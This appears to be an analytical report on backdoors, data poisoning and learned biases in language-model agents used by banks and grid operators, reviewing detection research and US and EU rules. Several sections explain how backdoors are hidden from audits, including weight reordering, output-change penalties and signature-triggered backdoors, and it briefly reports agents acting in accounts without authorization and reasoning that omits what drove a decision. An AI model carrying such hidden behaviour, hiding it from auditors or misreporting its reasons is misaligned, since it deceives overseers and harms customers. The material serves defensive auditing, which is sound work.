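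Some triggers that detectors found were not planted. A model can learn a false shortcut from skewed data, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this "natural trojan" like a planted one. A bank that gets an alarm on an honestly trained model may therefore have found a real flaw.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure it is gone. They call large language models a security crisis because the number of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea. They say this makes traditional detection methods obsolete, which seems too strong given Microsoft's results on fixed-phrase triggers.

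### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who also has the original model can look for a backdoor in the difference between the two models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The best method in the paper starts from the main directions in which the weights changed, as Watch the Weights does, but translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

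The researchers tested five backdoors, trained one of them in two ways, and made a stealthier variant of each model, which gave 12 settings. In 11 of these, the best method listed a word that named the backdoor among its top ten. But all the models came from one original with 4 billion weights, and the researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise the important word among many lists.

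An attacker can also hide a backdoor from each kind of comparison. Penalising a model during fine-tuning for any change on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, but the best weight-based method still found it. Reordering the model's internal units hid it from weight-based methods instead, because every weight seems to have moved even though the model's behaviour is unchanged. None of the methods withstood both tricks, so an auditor should use at least two.

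The researchers also trained control models that saw the trigger but always gave normal answers. One method, which looks for the trigger rather than the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models as in the poisoned ones. Without the controls, the high ranking would have looked like a successful detection.

### Why a standing bias escapes the scan

Suppose a bank runs Microsoft's scanner on the loan agent that undervalues businesses in a farming district. Step 1 may extract some old loan records, but the biased ones need not share any unusual phrase. Step 3 compares the agent's answers with and without each candidate string, but the agent is equally biased either way. In step 4, no string makes its answers suddenly alike. The scanner would correctly report finding no backdoor, and the agent would keep refusing loans to the farmers.

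In one *ToxScreen* attack, which comes close to a standing bias, the researchers trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. In the strongest version at each model size, 55% to 100% of answers that discussed him were negative. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their collection because a defender who does not already suspect the target will not find it by searching through tokens.

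If the bias concerns a named person or company, a defender can test a list of names instead of random tokens. A bank could put each of its 5,000 suppliers into the same purchasing decision and see which ones the agent favours. This is a matched-pair test, and it works only if the list includes the right names. A bias against seasonal income or small farms may not involve a name, so this test could miss it.

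Comparing the model with the original is more promising, because this method looks for what the model learned and does not depend on a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues included a similar bias against Musk in two of their 12 settings. Their best method failed in only one of the 12, so it must have ranked a revealing word near the top in at least one of those two. But the comparison cannot reveal a bias that the original model already had.

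### Backdoors that no practical scan can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard assumptions from cryptography. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, a program that approves or refuses each application. The firm can hide a backdoor with a digital signature, the technique that proves who sent a message:

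1. The firm creates a secret key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. It builds a check into the classifier that uses the public key to test whether small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amounts, contain a valid signature.
3. If they do, the classifier gives the decision the firm wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the honest version.

Anyone with the secret key can get an application approved by changing it slightly. An auditor who only submits applications would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which the proof assumes no feasible amount of computing can do. The method works with any classifier. Microsoft's scanner would have little to detect even with access to the model's files, because the classifier doesn't have to be trained on a trigger and a partly correct signature has no effect.

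An auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a second backdoor for certain simple networks that start from random numbers. The firm draws those numbers from a secretly altered distribution and then trains the network normally. Even an auditor with all the weights and training data would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to tell the altered network from an unaltered one.

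In the proof, "undetectable" means that no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing, and the result would fail if somebody found a fast way to solve the underlying problems. The construction that stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights covers only simple networks, not language models. Both constructions also require control of the training or the finished model, which an attacker who only plants web pages does not have. A bank that distrusts its supplier that much would need to supervise the training or have someone else do it.

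## Power grids and banks: how a learned bias could do harm, and what must be shown before use

The harm a hidden bias can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do without a person's approval. In late 2026, banks appeared to give language models more freedom than grid operators did, but neither industry publishes a full account of its agents.

### What banks and grid operators use

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. OCC (2026) includes credit decisions, payments, fraud detection, customer service and market activities among the normal uses. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), real-time credit decisions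 are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the next. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that examiners may also look closely at payment agents and at systems that release transactions held for suspected fraud.

The framework indicates what examiners expect to find, but not how many banks meet those expectations. A month earlier, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reported that three US regulators had been asking banks about the limits on their agents, whether people still take part in key decisions, and how a bank would shut an agent down. The questions focused on areas such as cyber defence.

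FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions reports of third-party agents acting in customers' bank accounts without authorization. Outsiders know least about trading, because firms rarely reveal how their systems work and were trading automatically long before language models existed.

Most published uses of AI on power grids are in planning. Before a new power station or data centre connects to the grid, engineers must study whether the network can handle it. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* describes agents that prepare the data and run parts of these studies for Duke Energy, a large US utility. Conventional simulation software does the calculations, and engineers make the final decisions. Amazon Web Services, which sells the system, says it cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours.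 Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US, also uses AI to speed up parts of the process.

A learned bias could still affect these studies. If an agent regularly entered too low an output for one type of solar farm, the software would calculate correctly from the wrong number, and the result would look normal to the engineer.

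Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article, compares two pilot projects. In one, a Fraunhofer research institute built an agent for grid control rooms that can only read data and call fixed analysis tools. In the other, a local network operator uses an agent to plan construction work, which requests missing documents by itself and writes what it reads into the planning data for staff to check. The planning agent can therefore do more lasting damage than the control-room agent, although its job sounds less dangerous.

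Utilities are moving towards wider use of AI. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Utility Dive's collection *AI in the Power Sector* includes articles on a utility that is turning to Google for AI-driven forecasts and on a New York audit that found a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI. But none of these accounts describes a language model that switches equipment on a live grid without a person involved.

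### One agent with wide permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK describe a hypothetical case in their joint guidance on agents. A firm gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

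In that case the attacker breaks in while the agent is running. A backdoor in the agent's weights could lead to the same payments without a break-in, and the agent's permissions would again determine how much money is lost. A standing bias could also be costly. For example, an agent that had learned to prefer one supplier's wording could renew overpriced contracts across the firm.

People must respond to errors faster on a power grid than in a payment system. A bank can sometimes recover a wrong payment the next day. A grid must balance supply and demand continuously, and protective equipment automatically disconnects parts of the network when supply and demand drift too far apart. An agent that controls generators could therefore cause damage before anyone reads its log.

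### A demand forecast trained on altered records

Grid operators already rely on conventional machine learning to forecast demand, schedule power stations and spot faults. Hershkovitz describes three problems that poisoned data could cause, none of which is a reported incident. An operator might prepare too little power for a heat wave, schedule so much that it destabilises the grid, or miss the early signs of a failing machine.

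Suppose a utility trains a forecasting model on three years of hourly records, 26,280 in all. Somebody with access to the archive lowers the recorded demand in the 100 hottest hours by 10%. True demand in those hours is about 10,000 megawatts (MW), so the model learns to predict 9,000. Averaged over all hours, the extra error is only

(100 × 1,000 MW) / 26,280 ≈ 3.8 MW

If the model's usual error is 150 MW, an engineer who checks the average error will hardly notice the bias. If the test records come from the same altered archive, the test will not reveal it at all, because the forecasts will match the false figures.

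In the next heat wave, the utility schedules 9,000 MW with 800 MW in reserve, and is 200 MW short. Operators would see demand rising during the day and could avoid a blackout by starting more generators, buying power from neighbouring utilities or paying factories to use less. The mistake would still be expensive, and much more dangerous if the neighbours were short as well.

The utility could find this fault before the heat wave by testing the model only on hot hours and comparing its output with meter readings from a separate system. The error in those hours would be 1,000 MW. As with the loan agent and the farming district, the affected cases have to be tested separately.

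The example assumes that the model fully learns the altered pattern, but real forecasts also use recent demand, which would correct some of the error. Evidence from actual grids is lacking. Hershkovitz cites research on poisoning smart grids, but the nearest of the memorandum's main case studies is medical. It found that small changes to the training data of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, led to wrong doses. The model used regression, a statistical method also common in demand forecasting, so the result shows that the method is vulnerable, but a utility cannot use it to estimate its own losses.

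### Many firms with the same model

In the loan example, the agent wrongly refuses a quarter of the applicants from a farming district. A farmer refused by one bank can try another, but this helps only if the second bank's agent makes different mistakes.

Suppose that four banks each wrongly refuse a proportion *q* of creditworthy farmers. Let *c* be the share of farmers for whom all four agents make the same decision because they share a base model. For the rest, the agents err independently. The chance that all four banks refuse a creditworthy farmer is

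*cq* + (1 − *c*)*q*⁴

With *q* at 0.25, this is 0.4% if the banks share no errors (*c* = 0), about 13% if they share half, and 25% if they share all of them. An audit of any single bank would find the same refusal rate in all three cases.

Shared errors also matter on a grid. If ten utilities each make independent errors of about 100 MW in forecasting demand, some cancel out, and the typical total error is about 316 MW (100 × √10). If all ten underestimate demand by 100 MW because they use the same biased model, the shortfall is 1,000 MW.

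Financial authorities have warned about this kind of failure for several years. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, included dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main risks of AI. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. Both bodies were analysing what could happen, and neither reported a crisis caused by a shared language model.

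The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), advises a bank to consider whether common data, assumptions or methods could make several of its models fail together. But a bank can examine only its own models. A supervisor would need to know which models all the banks use to see that half the banks depend on the same one. According to the Reuters report, regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models, and some officials wanted more attention to dependence on outside technology suppliers.

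Models from different suppliers can share errors too. FINOS points out that financial firms depend on outside sources for market data, credit references and lists of suspected money launderers. If a poisoned feed reached 20 banks, all of them could train on it, whichever model they had chosen. In Lee and colleagues' tests of investment advice, six models from six developers all favored the contrarian argument more often, so buying from different developers would not have removed that bias.

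Banks' mistakes may be less correlated than the simplest calculation suggests, because banks use different instructions, fine-tune on different customers' records and set different lending limits. A lender that avoids the shared mistake can also profit by lending to the creditworthy farmers whom the others refuse. But different fine-tuning is not a dependable protection, since the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' base models survived fine-tuning on clean records. Competition helps only if a lender notices the opportunity, which is hard when its own agent and its rivals' agents describe the same farmers as risky.

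Customers' agents could also act together. FedScoop quotes Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that agents told to look for risk could start a run on banks that "could really cripple our economy". If thousands of agents overreacted to a rumour in the same way, they could move their owners' deposits within minutes, even without communicating with each other.

### The March 2025 trading claim

An article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that several Western financial institutions detected unusual trading in March 2025 which suggested that attackers had subtly altered "data inputs and market signals". These changes supposedly distorted the institutions' models and created small opportunities for profit. The article doesn't name the institutions or attackers or give an amount of money, because the details "remain confidential".

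Even if the account is accurate, it may not describe poisoned training data. Feeding false prices to a working model can cause bad trades without changing the model's weights. The article's next technical example, an input altered to fool a trained model, also suggests this kind of attack. Unusual trading can also come from a faulty data feed or ordinary market manipulation, such as placing large orders and cancelling them.

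The article describes events "suggesting" an attack, then concludes that the episode "demonstrates" a new form of financial warfare. Nobody outside the institutions can check that conclusion, and no bank or regulator appears to have confirmed the story publicly, so it deserves no more weight than an anonymous report.

No confirmed case of poisoned training data causing a loss at a bank or grid operator appears to be on the public record. Hershkovitz's memorandum appeared 13 months after the supposed trading attack, and none of its four main cases comes from finance or power. The documented losses involve other methods. The Atlantic Council article cites $893 million in losses that the FBI attributed to schemes in which criminals used AI against their victims. The Reuters story describes a hack of South Korean banks in which the intruder probably used AI agents. Both differ from corrupting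 the data that a bank's own model learns from.

The lack of confirmed cases makes frequent, large losses less likely, but it is weak evidence against small ones. Hershkovitz notes that errors from a poisoned grid forecast look like ordinary model drift, and that errors from a poisoned financial model look like the effects of a change in economic conditions. A bank that lost money this way might record a bad quarter and retrain the model without finding out why it failed.

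### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the strictest advice in their joint guidance on agents. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An agent that approves loans, pays suppliers or controls power equipment would clearly fall outside this limit. The guidance is not legally binding, so a bank may ignore it.

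It contains one sentence on data poisoning, in a list of attacks that could degrade or bias an agent's decisions. Most of the recommendations concern permissions, identity and oversight. It also recommends testing agents in varied conditions and continuously monitoring their behaviour for signs of bias, both of which could provide evidence about what a model has learned. But the agencies admit that the results of current tests may change with small differences in wording and may not reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". That explains their caution, since it is sensible to limit the damage an agent can do if nobody can show that it is safe.

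Earlier guidance on AI data security, published in 2025 by several of the same agencies, recommends recording where data came from and using checksums and digital signatures. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Checksums would expose the tampering in the heat-wave example if the utility had calculated them before the attacker changed the archive. They would not help with the farming district, because they can show only that the unrepresentative records are unchanged.

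In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners, including its Australian counterpart, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. They advise against using language models to make safety decisions and call for human oversight and a way for systems to fail safely. They also encourage operators to test AI before connecting it to live equipment. Such a test shows only how the system behaves in the conditions tested, so operators would have to include conditions that expose a learned bias, such as rare weather.

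### US guidance for banks

In April 2026, the three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. For conventional models, they now recommend close to the right evidence: comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, monitoring its performance over time, and having independent experts challenge it. If a credit model wrongly predicted that many farmers would default, the comparison could reveal the error among those who received loans, but farmers the bank refused would have no repayment record.

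However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the exclusion and announces a coming request for information about banks' use of AI. It also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman confirmed in May that the revised guidance covers only traditional models and basic AI.

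If a bank replaces a conventional scoring model with a language model, the guidance's detailed advice on validation no longer applies, even though the language model is harder to test. The Federal Reserve and its partners say the bank's own risk management should decide the controls for systems the guidance excludes. The guidance is not enforceable even for conventional models, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

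The OCC partly filled the gap in November with a framework that OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin introducing it, describes as support for examiners. Its 16 topics include data governance, outside suppliers, testing and performance monitoring. Examiners weigh the consequences of an error, whether the bank can reverse it, how much the system does alone and where the system came from. In the OCC's sensible example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

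The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Greenberg Traurig notes that it sets no fixed controls for any tier, so an examiner may ask for a bias test even though the framework doesn't define a passing result. In practice, it also conflicts with the cybersecurity agencies' advice, which would keep agents out of real-time lending, while the OCC treats such lending as a critical use that needs stronger controls.

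One of the OCC's risk factors is whether a bank can trace an output to a reason good enough to use in the notice that lenders must send to refused applicants. Such a reason is useful to the applicant but is weak evidence of what the model learned. In tests reported in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, models' written reasoning left out the characteristic that had changed their decisions. The framework's advice on repairing mistakes may be more useful. Under that advice, a bank may identify everyone affected by a system's failure, not just the customer who complained, which would require looking for a pattern across many decisions.

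Fair lending law still applies, whatever software a bank uses. It provides penalties for discrimination after it happens, but no method for finding a bias in a language model before launch.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only binding law in this comparison that deals directly with training data for high-risk AI. Its requirements for the uses discussed here now take effect in December 2027. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company that supplies the system must examine the data for biases likely to harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. It must also consider where the data came from and what is missing. A proper check could have revealed that businesses in the farming district hardly appeared in the loan agent's training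 data.

Article 15 requires the finished system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and tampered pretrained models where appropriate. If the system keeps learning after release, the supplier must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs become its future inputs, as happens when a bank trains an agent on the agent's own wrongful refusals.

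Together, the two articles require a supplier to examine its data and show that its system performs well, but neither prescribes a test for hidden bias or a search for backdoors. A careless supplier could rely on an average accuracy figure that hides the errors in one district. For credit scoring and electricity, the supplier normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor.

The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not companies', so the small-business loan agent could fall outside it when the applicant is a company. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud and does not list trading or ordinary payments. For electricity, it covers safety components, but a model that only forecasts demand may not count as one.

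A bank that builds on another firm's language model faces a further difficulty under Article 10. It can examine its own fine-tuning records, but the bias may be in the supplier's pretraining data. The public summaries that the Act requires from suppliers would help little if they are as general as xAI's.

| Guidance or law | Force and scope | Evidence about data | Evidence about what the model learned |
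|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on agents | Advice; low-risk tasks only | Very little on training data | Recommends tests and monitoring, but admits that the methods are immature |
| Joint guidance on AI data security (2025) | Advice | Provenance records, checksums and signatures | Little |
| Joint principles for industrial control (2025) | Advice | Data quality and security | Tests before use, with no set test for learned bias |
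| US model-risk guidance (2026) | Advice; excludes generative and agentic AI | Data quality, including suppliers' data | Comparison with real outcomes, for conventional models |
| OCC framework (2026) | For examiners; no new requirements | Data governance is a topic for examiners | Testing is a topic, with no pass mark |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses | Representative data, origin and checks for bias | Accuracy and robustness, with no set test for hidden bias |

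### The objection from cost and trade secrets

Banks and utilities have a reasonable case against heavy testing requirements. T&D World reports that US power projects that began operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years waiting to connect, so an agent that speeds up grid-connection studies could bring real benefits, which heavy testing could delay. Small banks also cannot afford the specialists that large banks employ. The OCC wants AI to be available to all the banks it supervises "rather than only a few", according to Law360. In its request for comments on how it examines banks' technology, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell careless adoption from well-controlled experiments, and says that it does not want to deter useful technology.

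Suppliers also regard their training data as a trade secret, as xAI argued in its lawsuit against California. US regulators accept that a supplier might not give a bank its code, data or methods. Their guidance on conventional models still advises the bank to understand the supplier's development data and monitor the results, which is hard when the supplier shares nothing.

A bank can test the loan agent's behaviour without seeing the supplier's secrets. A matched-pair test needs only a few hundred pairs of applications. Small banks that use the same product could share a test, though each would still need to check the product with its own instructions and customers. Suppliers could also let an independent auditor inspect the training data in confidence, or give regulators access that banks do not have.

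Secrecy can still do harm even with such tests, because AuditBench showed that an auditor who can only talk to a model often misses a planted behaviour. A supplier that withholds its data and weights leaves the buyer with the weaker methods, so it would be fair to expect more from it, such as its own test results and a promise to pay for certain losses.

Leaving the matter to each bank doesn't remove the cost either, because a bank that saves money on testing may later spend some of it on lawyers and payments to customers. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The increase may look large partly because there were few such lawsuits in 2021. Politicians disagree about how far regulators should go.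 Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged them to reverse changes that she says weaken examiners' powers and leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

### How much testing would be enough

A bank could test the agent on matched pairs before launch and compare its live decisions across groups afterwards. A utility could replay old heat waves, storms and equipment failures in a simulator and compare the agent's actions with those of experienced operators. These tests measure how the model handles the cases that matter, even if its training data is poorly documented.

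Rare errors need far more trials than a typical launch test includes. If an agent makes a serious mistake in a proportion *p* of tasks, the number of independent trials without a mistake needed to rule out that rate with 95% confidence is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To support a claim of at most one mistake in 10,000 tasks, a utility would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. An agent that prepares 20 grid studies a month would take 125 years to complete that many, so the utility would have to use simulations. The result would apply only to the kinds of task simulated. If those included no heat waves, 30,000 successes would not rule out the altered demand forecast.

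The result would also apply only to the version tested. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says the OCC doubts whether a single validation is enough when a supplier can update the model or a bank can change its instructions. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks add AI terms to their supplier contracts. One useful term would let the bank keep running the tested version until it has finished testing the next one.
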